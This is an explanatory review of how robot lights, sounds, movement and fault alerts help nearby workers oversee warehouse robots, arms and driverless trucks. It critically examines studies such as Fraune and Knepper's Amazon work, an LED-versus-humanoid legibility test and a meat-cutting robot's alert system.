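# Robot state displays, fault alerts and logs, and how they affect oversight by nearby workers

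## Who oversees a robot on the floor, and what they need to know

Mobile robots, robot arms, driverless trucks and a few humanoids now work close to people who did not program them and often have no duty to watch them. These machines report on themselves in three ways. State displays are the lights, sounds, screens and floor projections that show what a machine is doing or about to do. Researchers also call them external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs. Fault alerts signal that the machine has detected a failure or needs help. Operation logs are time-stamped records of its sensor readings, decisions and faults, and of the times people intervened. The argument for all three is that people oversee a machine better when they can see its condition. Oversight here means noticing what the machine does, understanding it, deciding whether to act, and being able to act.

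Suppose a robot halts in the middle of a warehouse aisle. A worker comes up behind it with a loaded cart and has to decide whether to squeeze past, wait, help it along or get someone to shut it down. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, report five small studies at Amazon warehouses that show why this decision is hard. One of the two researchers worked a shift moving carts by hand, in walkways mostly 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, with carts nearly as wide as the walkway. People pass each other there by a shared convention that whoever can move more easily gives way, and they use eye contact and context to work out which side to take. The robot doesn't make eye contact. It may also have halted needlessly, since the robots in these studies sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects, and their safety systems then slowed or stopped them. An automatic halt like this is called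 a protective stop, as distinct from an emergency stop, which a person triggers. From behind, the worker can't easily tell whether the robot has stopped for a reflection, stopped for a pedestrian or broken down.

Workers draw conclusions from unexplained halts. One participant watched a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason, decided that it had good brakes, and added, "I think it could stop for a person." The participant did not yet know whether the robot's sensors could detect people. In a later study, most groups of workers asked that robots stop briefly to show that they had noticed someone nearby. If a manufacturer made robots do this and changed nothing else, a halt caused by a reflection would look like an acknowledgement.

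### Operators, co-workers and bystanders

What the worker can do about the halted robot depends on her role. *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* summarises a scheme by the researcher Scholtz with five roles for people around robots: supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic and bystander. Three positions matter most on a shop floor.

An assigned operator is responsible for watching the robot and usually has the training, screen and authority to do so. When Amazon was testing Proteus, a flat robot that lifts and carries carts, each unit had two chaperones nearby to stop it if it did something unexpected. An operator can also work from another room, where they can see the robot's data well but have a poor view of the aisle.

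The co-worker shares a task with the machine, for instance by loading parts that a robot arm then picks up. This person sees the machine up close for hours, knows its normal rhythm and can often pause it, but also has their own part of the task to do.

*10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research* describes a bystander as someone who "does not interact with a robot but shares the same space". Bystanders see only the outside of the robot. They can wait, walk around it or call somebody. They also affect it unintentionally when they step into its path and set off its collision avoidance.

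The worker with the cart is a bystander on this scheme. Fraune and Knepper think many industrial employees are in her position, sharing a space with robots more than collaborating with them. A pedestrian who dislikes a delivery robot can cross the road, but this worker's job keeps her in the aisle, perhaps for years, and the robots may have arrived after she took it. The term "nearby worker" here covers all three positions and means anyone working within reach or in the path of an autonomous machine, whether or not their job includes supervising it.

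Evidence from public places suggests that people with no assigned role do a fair amount of robot oversight. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews observations of robots that their makers present as fully autonomous, and notes that passers-by often clear space for them, adapt to their movement or, in Tallinn, free them from snow. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers put seemingly uncertain robots on city streets and counted 29 passers-by who helped during 15.5 hours. Two researchers controlled the robots remotely, so the study measures people's willingness to help but does not show how often real robots need it. It is unclear whether workers with delivery targets would help as readily.

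### The machines

Automated guided vehicles (AGVs) traditionally follow fixed routes, which people nearby can learn. Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) plan their own routes, so a worker has to read or guess the robot's next turn. Both are transport and logistics robots, the largest class of professional service robots. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), counted 117,500 robots in this class sold in 2025, or 47 per cent of the professional market. The count includes delivery robots.

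Robot arms are far more numerous. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, also from September 2026, put the stock of industrial robots at 5 million, but that total does not separate arms behind fences from arms beside people. The difference matters for oversight because a fence removes much of the need for a state display. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses a classification with five levels: isolation behind barriers, coexistence (the same arrangement without barriers), synchronised work in separate areas, cooperation on different tasks in one area, and collaboration on the same task.

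Humanoids attract more attention than their numbers warrant. The federation puts the number of full-size models in 2025 at about 7,000 and describes most current uses as specialised and often dependent on a human teleoperator. The Korea Times' *CJ Logistics deploys humanoid robots at warehouses in Korea* (2026) reports that the company's first use of humanoids in an actual logistics process consists of two machines that put cushioning into boxes. Unlike a wheeled cart, a humanoid has to balance, so it may fall when its power goes off.

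Driverless haul trucks are at the other end of the range. Komatsu (2026) announced in April that it had commissioned its 1,000th such truck, with a 290-tonne payload, at a gold mine in Nevada. A person near one is more likely to be driving another vehicle than on foot, and needs to see from much further away what the truck is about to do.

### What the machine can show

Operational transparency means that people can observe a machine's current state, next action and faults while it runs, and reconstruct them afterwards. Displays and alerts serve the first purpose, and logs serve the second. This is narrower than "AI transparency" in general, which also covers the data a developer used to train the robot's model and how a neural network turns camera images into steering commands. Those details may matter to an engineer or a regulator, but a worker with a cart nearby has a few seconds and wants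 to know whether the robot is about to move.

In robotics, "transparency" can also mean nearly the opposite. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing-through" from "seeing-into". Seeing-through means that the user of a remote-control system forgets it is there and feels present at the robot's location. Seeing-into means that an interface shows what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next, and operational transparency is of this kind. A teleoperated humanoid could make its distant operator feel fully present while showing the person standing beside it little about what it is doing.

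The most common scheme for sorting this information comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model, known as SAT, with three levels:

- Level 1 is the machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. On the halted robot this could be a light that means "stopped", a turn signal, or a label with its destination. One Amazon worker asked for exactly that, a sign on the back of Proteus with the number of the chute it was heading for.
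- Level 2 is the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the machine takes into account. A screen might show "person detected" or "obstacle ahead".
- Level 3 is the machine's projection of what will happen, with its likelihood of success and its uncertainty: "moving again in 20 seconds", or "no clear route found".

A turn signal concerns the future, but it belongs to level 1 because it shows what the robot intends to do. Level 3 covers predicted results. The "why" of level 2 is much coarser than the model explanation that operational transparency leaves out. For example, a worker can check the reason "waiting for a person to clear" by looking up the aisle.

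The model's three levels are based on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the relevant facts, understands them and anticipates what comes next, with each stage building on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require their own levels to build on one another, and suggest that under time pressure a proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. For example, a worker in an aisle who knows that the robot has stopped and will move in 20 seconds can wait without knowing why it stopped. Extra information also takes time to read. Experiments covered later test which combinations of information help in practice.

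The Amazon workers mostly asked for level 1 information (direction, changes of path, destination). The one large exception was that they wanted to know whether the robot had sensed them. Several were also uncomfortable because they did not understand all of the existing lights and sounds, so more signals alone would not have been enough for them. Fraune and Knepper caution that nobody has yet tested these suggestions in the field, and that people sometimes dislike what they asked for once they have it.

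All three levels convey the robot's own estimate, which can be wrong. A robot that mistakes a reflection for a box would show "obstacle ahead", which correctly reports its estimate even though the floor is empty. A display is arguably most useful for oversight in such cases, because a worker who can see the empty floor can tell from the message that the robot has made a mistake. Without the message, she would see only that the robot had stopped.

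### Oversight as a chain

For a signal to end in a useful correction, several things have to go right in order. The machine emits the signal, somebody notices it, that person understands it, chooses the right action, and is able to carry the action out in time. If each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is their product:

P(success) = P(emitted) × P(noticed) × P(understood) × P(right action) × P(in time)

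In an example with invented numbers, the robot always emits the signal, and the four later steps succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Their product is 0.403, so the whole chain works about 40 per cent of the time, even though each step works at least 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose a designer raises the signal's legibility, the share of observers who interpret it correctly, from 80 to 100 per cent. A test of the display would rightly record a large improvement, but overall success on the floor rises only from 40 to 50 per cent, so half of the failures still go uncorrected. If the nearby worker has no stop button within reach, so that the last step succeeds only one time in ten, the same improvement in legibility raises overall success from about 6 per cent to about 7. Overall success can never exceed the success rate of the weakest step. For overall success to reach 90 per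 cent, each of the four uncertain steps would have to succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

People in different roles have trouble with different parts of oversight. A chaperone two metres away with a stop control can easily stop the robot, but after a quiet week may have trouble noticing that something is wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe this general difficulty as the automation conundrum, in which a human supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively as the system becomes more reliable. A bystander tends to notice the robot because it is in her way, but she has no training in what its lights mean and perhaps no authority to touch it.

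Multiplying five numbers simplifies how oversight works in practice. A worker may notice that the robot has stopped before seeing any light, or may ask a colleague, and so skip a link. The links also interact, since a more detailed message may be easier to understand but slower to read. The first number should be lower than in the example, because a machine cannot report a fault it has not detected. Most experiments also study people who have already been put in a position to notice problems and given the authority to act on them. Of the 17 transparency experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues found, about half were military, mainly with people directing drones or supporting ground troops, and only one came from robotics.

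### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who ask whether a display or alert "works" may be measuring any of four things, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near a machine, as distinct from the measured risk of injury. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) had industrial workers meet large vehicles in person and in virtual reality. The workers preferred the vehicles to pass 1.5 to 2 metres away. That is about the full width of the Amazon walkways, so a robot there could make people uneasy even if it went years without touching anyone.

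Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the current situation. Chen and colleagues use "proper use" for accepting a correct machine, "disuse" for overriding a correct one, and "misuse" for accepting a mistaken one. They state that transparency need not raise trust, since a person who learns that a system is unreliable ought to trust it less. A display that makes everyone more confident may therefore have made things worse. The worker who admired the robot's brakes, for example, became more confident after the halt without good reason.

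The last step is successful intervention, in which someone stops, corrects or frees the robot in the right way and soon enough. Well-calibrated trust helps workers choose what to do, but they also need a means of doing it, such as a stop button.

Injury is the most important outcome and the hardest to study, because serious accidents are too rare to show up in an experiment with twenty participants. It can also vary independently of the other three outcomes. A working protective stop can prevent injury to a worker who never noticed the robot. A worker who correctly reads a "stuck" signal and goes to pull the robot free has done her oversight job, but her hands are now next to a machine that may start moving.

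## Lights, sounds, projections and movement that show a robot's state

A state display works in four steps. First, the control software enters an internal state, for example when the laser scanner detects an object in the safety zone or a wheel motor loses power. Second, the software matches that state to one of a few messages that a designer wrote in advance, such as "stopped" or "needs help". Third, a code converts the message into a physical signal, such as a red lamp that flashes once a second. Fourth, someone sees the lamp and works out what it means from what they know about lamps, this robot and the place where it has stopped.

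Information can be lost when a robot's state is reduced to a few messages, and again when those messages are turned into signals. In *What Is the Robot Thinking?*, Billmers (2017) built displays for a robot arm whose safety system reduced everything to three messages: running, blocked by a safety violation, and waiting for the worker to finish something. Most of this loss is harmless, since a worker who has to step back doesn't need to know which camera detected her. It is worse when two messages that call for different actions share one signal, because even a worker who has memorised what every signal means has to guess which message is meant.

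The last step depends on the viewer, and experiments with participants mostly measure this step. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, recorded both legibility and "intuitiveness", which is how easy people say a signal is to understand without instruction. People can rate a signal as easy to understand and still misread it if they are confident in the wrong meaning.

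### Lamp colours and flashing

Lamps are cheap, work in a noisy hall and don't require workers to share a language. A single lamp can vary in colour, brightness and flashing rate, and a strip of LEDs can also show a position or a direction.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 gives general meanings for the colours of indicator lights on machines. Red means an emergency, yellow an abnormal condition, green a normal condition, blue a condition that requires the operator to act, and white anything neutral. Schreiter and colleagues work from a shorter version, with green for "normal operation" or "ready" and red for a warning or failure.

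These colours show only the general category of a robot's state. A red lamp shows that something is wrong, but not what is wrong or whether the machine is about to move. A green lamp can mislead on a mobile robot, because normal operation includes driving at walking pace. A worker who reads it like a green traffic light could take it as permission to step in front of the robot.

Experimenters have also given the same colour conflicting meanings. Ibrahim, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays*, put an LED strip on a robot arm that shared a table with a person. Green meant that the arm would stop if a hand entered its path, and red meant that it would keep going. On the mobile robot that Schreiter and colleagues used, a pulsing red light meant an error, and the robot was standing still. A worker might reasonably walk up to that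 robot to see what was wrong, but the same reaction to the arm would put her hand in its way. Ibrahim and colleagues explained their colours to participants in written instructions beforehand, but a visitor or a new employee would have to guess.

Blue has a similar problem. LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces*, used blue lights to show which arm of a two-armed robot was about to move. Under the IEC scheme, blue means the operator must act.

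Red signals have also caused problems in road research. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports a virtual-reality study with 32 participants, in which several driverless vehicles showed pedestrians coordinated signals. Participants felt safer and crossed more cautiously, but the red signals confused them and made them uncomfortable. One plausible reason is that red on a vehicle can mean either that the vehicle is stopping or that the pedestrian should stop, and these readings lead to opposite actions.

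### What the standards specify

The International Organization for Standardization's standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), sets safety requirements and ways of verifying them. It applies to both AGVs and AMRs. Howey and colleagues point out that it covers physical safety but not how safe people feel. The German standards body, DIN (2026), published a draft revision on 26 June, so the requirements may soon change.

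Standards can require a robot to convey a message without specifying the signal. Schreiter and colleagues took their message types from existing standards for industrial robots but designed the signals themselves. They note that ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, an American standard for driverless vehicles, offer little guidance on how to make such information legible. A manufacturer could therefore meet a requirement to warn people by using a signal that few of them understand. Legal duties to communicate a machine's planned actions, discussed later with operation logs, carry the same risk. ISO 11429 (ISO, 1996) sets out a general system of auditory and visual danger and information signals, but it is not specific to robots.

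The VDMA, the German association of machinery manufacturers, tried to fill part of this gap in 2023 with a recommendation on the design of visible and audible signals for driverless trucks. Howey and colleagues followed it when they equipped their test truck with four colour-changing LED strips and a loudspeaker. The truck flashed amber before steering around a person. The recommendation isn't binding, but agreement between manufacturers would be useful even if the agreed signals were no more intuitive than others, because a worker who meets three brands of truck would have only one code to learn. First-time visitors would gain less because they wouldn't know any of the codes.

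### Turn signals and lights near the moving part

Most adults already know what turn signals mean because cars use them. LeMasurier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which turn signals reduced collisions between people and a service robot changing lanes in a hallway.

The results at Amazon were more mixed. Fraune and Knepper had 16 workers follow a cart-moving robot and then approach it from the front. The robot had LED strips as turn signals at its top, its bottom, both or neither. Some workers recognised the car-like pattern, and one described the lights as the main indicator of what the robot would do. Others did not realise the lights were meant to work like a car's, and one of them suggested adding brake lights and "a real turn signal".

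A car's turn signal works largely through position, because the flashing lamp is on the side towards which the car will turn. An LED strip that runs across the whole robot loses some of this position cue. To signal a left turn, Schreiter and colleagues swept a yellow light along the strip from left to right. That direction is correct for someone facing the robot, because the robot's left is on their right, but it is backwards for a worker walking behind. Only 33 per cent of participants recognised the sweep as a turn signal.

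For a two-armed robot, the equivalent question is which arm will move next. LeMasurier and colleagues had 84 people sort coloured blocks at a table shared with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Before moving an arm, the robot either gave one of six signals or only paused. The light signals were on-screen eyes that shifted towards the arm, a light on the arm itself, and an LED bracelet near the gripper. For the movement signals, the robot turned its head, twitched its forearm, or opened and closed its gripper. Each person saw only one version, so the researchers could ask afterwards whether they had noticed a signal without having prompted them to look for one.

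On a seven-point scale for noticing, the bracelet averaged 5.8 and the bare pause 2.9. When participants were asked to circle the part of the robot that had given the signal, 86 per cent chose correctly for the bracelet and 22 per cent for the forearm twitch. The bracelet's lead over the other signals on the noticing scale was not statistically significant, but with 12 people per version the study could have detected only large differences. More importantly for oversight, people's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between the versions, and neither noticing nor understanding predicted how fast they finished the task.

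A light also has to be where people are already looking. Ibrahim and colleagues first mounted their robot's screen at head height, found in pilot trials that it was outside the view of people assembling blocks, and moved it down to the table.

### Sound and speech

Sound can reach workers who are looking at their own work. The Amazon workers in Fraune and Knepper's studies wanted sounds mainly where they might not see the robot. They asked for a noise before a robot came out of a blind corner, because a loaded cart takes time to slow down, and a beep when a distracted person got too close. Speech can convey more than a lamp because one sentence can name a cause, a place and a request.

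Designers still often rule out sound. Billmers, LeMasurier and colleagues, and Ibrahim and colleagues all chose visual or movement signals partly because factories are noisy. This is a sensible assumption, but their experiments did not test it, and noise varies a lot between workplaces. Sound has other drawbacks. In an aisle with six robots, workers may not be able to tell which one beeped. Speech takes seconds to hear and requires a language that everyone on the shift understands. People may also stop responding to a robot that beeps at every passer-by, just as they may with false alarms.

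### Floor displays, projection and augmented reality

A floor display can mark a location, which lamps and beeps do poorly. In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Billmers compared displays for a cell around a 375-kilogram industrial arm that stopped when its sensors detected a person too close. Participants did a simulated manufacturing task with a coloured floor display, lights on the arm, a screen showing a live simulation of the cell, or no display.

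The displays reduced the average time people blocked the robot by at least 12 per cent compared with the group that had none. People with the floor display cleared blockages about 20 per cent faster than people with the other displays, and the arm lights helped people avoid causing blockages. These results are stronger evidence than most ratings because they measure what people did. However, they apply to people whom Billmers had trained with a manual for each display.

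A mobile robot can carry a projector and draw its planned path on the ground ahead of it. LeMasurier and colleagues list the limits of projection. It needs a flat surface, poor or changing light can make the image hard to see, and the robot or an object in the workspace can block the beam. A flat image also shows little about an arm that moves up and down. An augmented reality headset can draw a path in the air, but only its wearer sees it. It is therefore useful to an assigned operator but unsuitable as the only signal for bystanders.

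Machines can also project warnings about hazards other than themselves. In *See What I See* (2026), driverless vehicles projected hazards from surrounding traffic onto the road, with directional cues and a colour code for risk. In a virtual reality test with twenty people, the projections changed where participants looked and reduced their risk of colliding with other vehicles. The test did not involve warehouse work, and a cluttered floor leaves less room for an image than a road does. The Amazon workers proposed a simpler warning, a beacon at the end of an aisle that lights up when a robot is inside.

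### The robot's own movement

Movement requires no extra hardware, and people use it as a signal whether or not a designer intended it as one. Fraune and Knepper designed their turn-signal test around lights and often prompted participants to discuss them. Workers still commented on movement twice as often as on safety, and four times as often as on any other feature except the lights. Howey and colleagues cite earlier user tests suggesting that people predict a truck's path mainly from its current movement and may not consider lights or sounds at all.

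Roboticists distinguish predictable movement, which is what people expect once they know the robot's goal, from legible movement, which helps people work out the goal early. If people know a robot is going to a loading bay, they expect it to move in a straight line. But a robot heading for the left of two bays might drift left sooner than it needs to, so that people can rule out the right bay. Legible movement can therefore be less predictable.

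The Amazon workers wanted robots to move predictably, in straight lines with few jerks, at a constant distance from the walls, and in the same way whether or not the person nearby was in a hurry. None of them suggested legible movement. When Fraune and Knepper asked them to act out a robot meeting someone head-on, they tended to imitate blinkers or wave towards the side on which they would pass. The workers may never have seen a robot use legible movement, so this doesn't count against it, and Fraune and Knepper recommend testing it during actual encounters.

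The timing of a manoeuvre also seems to matter. Howey and colleagues had ten employees of a forklift manufacturer in Hamburg stand still while a truck approached and steered around them, and squeeze a pressure-sensitive trigger whenever they felt threatened. In the real encounters, they squeezed hardest as the truck began to swerve, and they named the start of the swerve and the sideways distance as the main sources of discomfort. When they designed their own paths in virtual reality, they combined a medium sideways distance with an early swerve. They may have preferred an early swerve because it leaves more room or because it shows sooner that the truck will go around, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

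Movement can be seriously misleading as a signal because people infer abilities from it that the robot may lack. The Amazon worker who saw a robot stop abruptly thought it could stop for a person. Another watched a robot avoid obstacles and concluded that "safety is its concern." In the block-sorting experiment, 19 of the 84 participants believed that Baxter sensed them and worked around them, although its arms followed fixed positions. Thirteen of those 19 believed this even though they also reported having to work around the robot.

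People can also miss a movement signal because it looks like the robot's ordinary work. Of LeMasurier and colleagues' six signals, the opening and closing of the gripper scored lowest for noticing and highest for understanding. This is probably because Baxter constantly opened and closed its gripper to pick up blocks, so people understood the movement as part of the task and did not recognise it as a signal.

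Once a robot has stopped, its movement no longer shows what it will do next. A worker stuck behind it with her cart needs that information then, so she has to get it from lamps, text or speech.

### Five messages with LEDs and with speech

Schreiter and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these channels. They used a wheeled robot with a built-in LED strip and, for half of the signals, mounted NAO on top of it, a small humanoid robot that could turn its head, point and speak. They showed the same five messages in both forms, first in short online videos, with 97 participants remaining after attention checks, and then live to 139 participants at the Deutsches Museum in Munich.

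After each message, participants chose what the robot had communicated from six options: it was trying to get attention, operating normally, communicating nothing, announcing a turn, communicating an error, or going to keep moving forward. Random guessing would give a legibility of about 17 per cent. The percentages in the table combine both settings.

| Message | LED strip | NAO | Result with LEDs | Result with NAO |
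|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Pulsing green | Sits still | – | – |
| Attention | White, two pulses a second | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% correct | 85% correct |
| Left turn | Yellow light sweeps along the strip | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" | 33% correct | 77% correct |
| Error | Red, one pulse a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms, says that something went wrong | 77% correct | 91% correct |
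| Path blocked | Red, one pulse a second | Points at the obstacle and asks people to clear it | 77% chose "error" | 54% chose "error" |

The gap is largest for attention and turns. A white pulse has no fixed meaning outside the experiment, while NAO's signals more or less gave the answer in words. The turn figures also need caution because the answer options covered only whether the robot had announced a turn, not its direction. Someone who recognised the yellow sweep as a turn signal but wrongly expected the robot to go right would have scored as correct. For a worker choosing which side to pass on, that mistake could be worse than not noticing the signal.

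The LEDs did much better with errors, presumably because people learn the meaning of red from traffic lights and household appliances. Even so, 77 per cent of people read the LEDs correctly, compared with 91 per cent for NAO, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). This contradicts Schreiter and colleagues' conclusion that the LEDs are "equally effective" for simple states such as errors. It would be more accurate to conclude that the LEDs' disadvantage is smaller for errors than for turns or requests for attention.

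The results for the blocked path are hard to interpret. "Error" and "path blocked" shared the same red pulse, so people could not tell them apart from the LEDs, although they call for different responses. A worker might leave a broken robot to a technician but move a pallet out of its way herself. The answer list also had no "path blocked" option, so a person who understood NAO's request had to choose between "error" and "tried to get attention", both reasonable answers. The 77 per cent for the LEDs therefore does not show that people understood the situation better. When NAO pointed without speaking, the share who chose "error" fell to 28 per cent, and some people took the gesture as a request for attention.

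NAO's legibility across all its messages was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the LEDs. NAO scored well above 0.55 for attention, turns and errors, so it presumably did much worse on the other messages. A humanoid that sits still may well look as though it is communicating nothing. The green light for "idle", by contrast, was about equally legible in both settings.

### From video to the museum floor

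Average legibility across both kinds of signal fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 at the museum, with a larger drop for the LEDs than for NAO. Schreiter and colleagues suggest noise, distractions and different viewing angles as likely causes. The participants and procedures also differed. Online participants could replay a video, while museum visitors watched each signal in groups of 5 to 30 and answered on their phones or on paper. Part of the drop may therefore come from the test format rather than the robot's physical presence.

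The museum visitors had one advantage over warehouse workers, who would have to notice the signal first. The researchers screened off the area and played a sound at the start and end of each message, so visitors knew when to look. Replacing the invented 0.8 for understanding in the previous section's chain of oversight with the museum's 0.35 lowers the overall chance of success from about 40 to about 18 per cent.

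Unlike the participants, workers see the same robot every day and can learn what its lights mean. The researchers recruited the online group in public places in Munich, on social media and at an industrial fair, and the museum group were visitors interested in technology. The 0.35 is therefore better evidence about visitors and new employees than about a trained crew. Training would probably improve understanding of the LEDs most, since speech needs little explanation, but the experiment did not test this.

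In a study by Howey and colleagues, ten workers rated the same manoeuvres an average of 0.7 points lower on a five-point safety scale in virtual reality than in person, and said the virtual truck seemed closer and faster. Virtual-reality tests may therefore underestimate how comfortable people will feel, whereas online tests may overestimate how well they will understand a signal. Each gap comes from a single study, so neither is precise enough to use as a correction factor.

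### Whether lights add anything to good movement

If people mostly watch how a robot moves, improving its movement might help more than adding lights. *Interactions Between Workers and Automated Guided Vehicles* (Han, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this in virtual reality, where participants worked around an ordinary AGV, one with a model that predicts motion, and one with both the model and LED patterns. The AGV with both scored significantly higher for perceived safety than the ordinary one.

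Han and colleagues take this as a sign that explicit communication makes people feel safer. But their comparison changes the prediction and the lights at the same time, so it doesn't show that the lights made the difference. That would require the version with both to do better than the version with prediction alone, and their abstract gives no result for that comparison. They also asked participants how understandable the vehicles were and how much they trusted them, but the only significant improvement in the abstract is in perceived safety.

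The tests with the truck in Hamburg also don't show whether its amber light made workers feel safer. The light flashed the same way in every run and only the truck's path varied, so the workers' reactions show how much the path mattered.

In the robot-arm experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 18 people assembled blocks beside the arm under three conditions: the red and green LEDs alone, the LEDs with a face on a tablet that reacted when a hand entered the arm's path, and the LEDs with a face whose background colour changed before the arm moved. The face looked watchful when the arm was going to stop and angry when it was not. People rated the robot as more interactive with the reactive face (6.4 out of 9) than with the LEDs alone (4.8). But the faces did not significantly change how well people said they could anticipate collisions, how long their hands stayed in the arm's path, or how quickly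 they finished.

The LEDs were on in every condition, so the experiment tested the effect of the faces, not the lights. With LEDs alone, hands spent about half a second in the arm's path when the light was red and about one second when it was green, which hints that people used the colours. But the arm also waited for hands in green mode, which alone could have lengthened the time, and the researchers did not test the difference between the colours. One participant reported having "barely paid attention" to the robot and staying where a collision was impossible. That may be a better strategy than reading the display for a worker who has her own task to finish.

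None of these three experiments isolates what a light adds to a robot that already moves well. Billmers's experiment did include a group without displays and found that the displays helped, but it used a fixed cell where the main problem was people blocking the arm. For mobile robots in aisles, the strongest evidence for lights is still the hallway experiment with blinkers. A test of the light's own effect would have workers meet a robot on the same path with the light on, with it off and with a misleading light, while researchers record whether the workers step aside in time.

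### Which messages suit which channel

Schreiter and colleagues recommend using lamps to show a robot's status and richer signals to show what it is about to do. The evidence supports this division, with some changes.

A lamp suits a message that stays true for a while, belongs to a familiar category and calls for the same response whatever the cause, such as "operating normally" or "fault, keep clear". When the worker has to do something specific, a fault lamp needs words to go with it. For the halted robot in the aisle, a red pulse could attract attention while a screen showed "path blocked: move pallet". Text works in a noisy place, but the worker has to be close enough to read it. Speech remains useful when she is looking elsewhere. At a minimum, a robot should use different lights for "broken" and "blocked". Under the IEC scheme, a blocked robot that needs a person to clear its way would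 arguably show blue.

Movement is a good way to show a robot's direction, supported by a light on the side towards which it will turn. The robot should keep to a steady line and begin avoiding manoeuvres early, so that people know where to walk without having to decode a signal. Workers can't tell a robot's destination from its movement until late. A plain sign with the chute number, as one Amazon worker suggested, would show the destination better than any colour.

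Workers asked most insistently for a signal that the robot has detected them, but no way of giving that signal has been proven yet. The brief stop that most groups at Amazon suggested is too easy to confuse with other stops. A dedicated lamp would avoid that confusion if it came on only when the sensors had identified a person. Researchers would still need to test what workers do when the lamp stays off, since they might take that as a warning, assume the bulb is broken, or see no meaning in it.

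## Fault alerts and false alarms

Responding to a fault alert takes more effort than reading a state display, because somebody has to leave what they are doing and deal with the machine. Software compares a monitored quantity, such as the current in a motor or the force on a tool, with a threshold. When the quantity crosses the threshold, the machine sends a message (a lamp, a tone or a line of text) to someone who may be beside the machine or in another building. Like a display, an alert can fail because people do not notice it, do not understand it or cannot act on it. It can also fail earlier, if the quantity is a poor indicator of the fault or the threshold is too high or too low.

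### A meat-cutting robot that calls a person over

Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, built a system that goes through all these steps. A commercial robot arm holds an electric carving knife and cuts pork beside a worker. The researchers assume that the worker has other things to do, perhaps carrying meat to several such stations, and will not watch every cut. The robot therefore has to attract her attention when something goes wrong. Three checks control one LED lamp, which is otherwise green:

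- An overhead camera looks for 21 points on a human hand. If it finds a hand in an outer zone that the arm can't reach, the lamp turns yellow. If the hand enters the robot's working area, the arm stops and the lamp turns red.
- A force sensor in the knife mount measures resistance. The researchers found the largest force that occurs in normal cutting and set the threshold somewhat above it. A stronger force suggests that the knife has hit bone or a fixture, so the arm stops and the lamp turns red.
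- After each cut, a second camera compares the meat's position with its position before the cut. A clean cut should barely move the meat, but a knife that catches on a bone drags it along. If the meat has moved too far, the lamp turns red to call the worker over to inspect the cut.

The third check converts the movement into a percentage that the researchers call uncertainty. The software draws a box around the meat before and after the cut, takes the average distance *d* between the matching corners, and calculates

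uncertainty = tanh(β × d)

This function is 0 when the meat has not moved and approaches 1 as the movement grows, and β sets how fast it rises. In trials, a movement of 1.1 centimetres gave about 12 per cent, 2.9 centimetres gave 46 per cent and 4.5 centimetres gave 93 per cent. These percentages are rescaled distances, not probabilities of a bad cut, and a different β would give the same cut a different percentage. The researchers did not check what share of cuts with a reading of 46 per cent had failed.

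Parekh and colleagues tested the hand camera with five people, who reached into the working area 50 times in total while the arm moved without its knife. The camera detected the hand 47 times, which is 94 per cent (the paper gives 96), and raised no false alarms. With only 50 trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 17 per cent.

The force sensor detected the bone in all 20 trials in which a 3D-printed bone was placed in the knife's path. But every cut had a bone in it, so a sensor that stopped the arm on every cut would have scored just as well, and the test can't show how often this one would stop the arm needlessly.

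Like the red pulse in the museum experiment, the red lamp has more than one meaning. The worker may need to pull back her hand, check the knife or inspect the meat. The blade may still be running when the lamp is on, because the hand check halts only the arm. The researchers mention that switching off the knife could be added later.

Ten meat-processing experts and 10 roboticists watched a demonstration, and 17 of the 20 preferred the automatic stop to an emergency stop button. Nobody measured whether a busy worker notices the lamp, comes over and responds correctly.

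### Faults that a machine detects late or not at all

An alert may come too late to prevent the damage. The arm took 2.1 seconds on average to stop after the knife touched a bone, and in three of the 20 trials it took more than four seconds. Parekh and colleagues think the knife slid over the bone, and they suggest adjusting the force threshold. A lower threshold would probably stop the arm sooner, but would also stop it during more ordinary cuts. The meat-movement check compares pictures after the cut has ended, so it can prevent a second bad cut but not the first.

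The stopping times for the hand camera and the knife are not comparable, because the researchers timed them from different points. The camera's average of about a hundredth of a second seems far quicker, but it was measured from when the software detected the hand, not from when the hand entered the working area, while the knife's time was measured from physical contact.

Other faults produce no alert. In three trials the camera failed to find a hand that was in the working area, so the hand check did not turn the lamp red. A cut that goes wrong without moving the meat would also pass the third check. A green lamp means only that no monitored quantity has crossed its threshold, but a worker could easily take it to mean that nothing is wrong. If she stops looking for faults as a result, she is worse off than she would be with no lamp.

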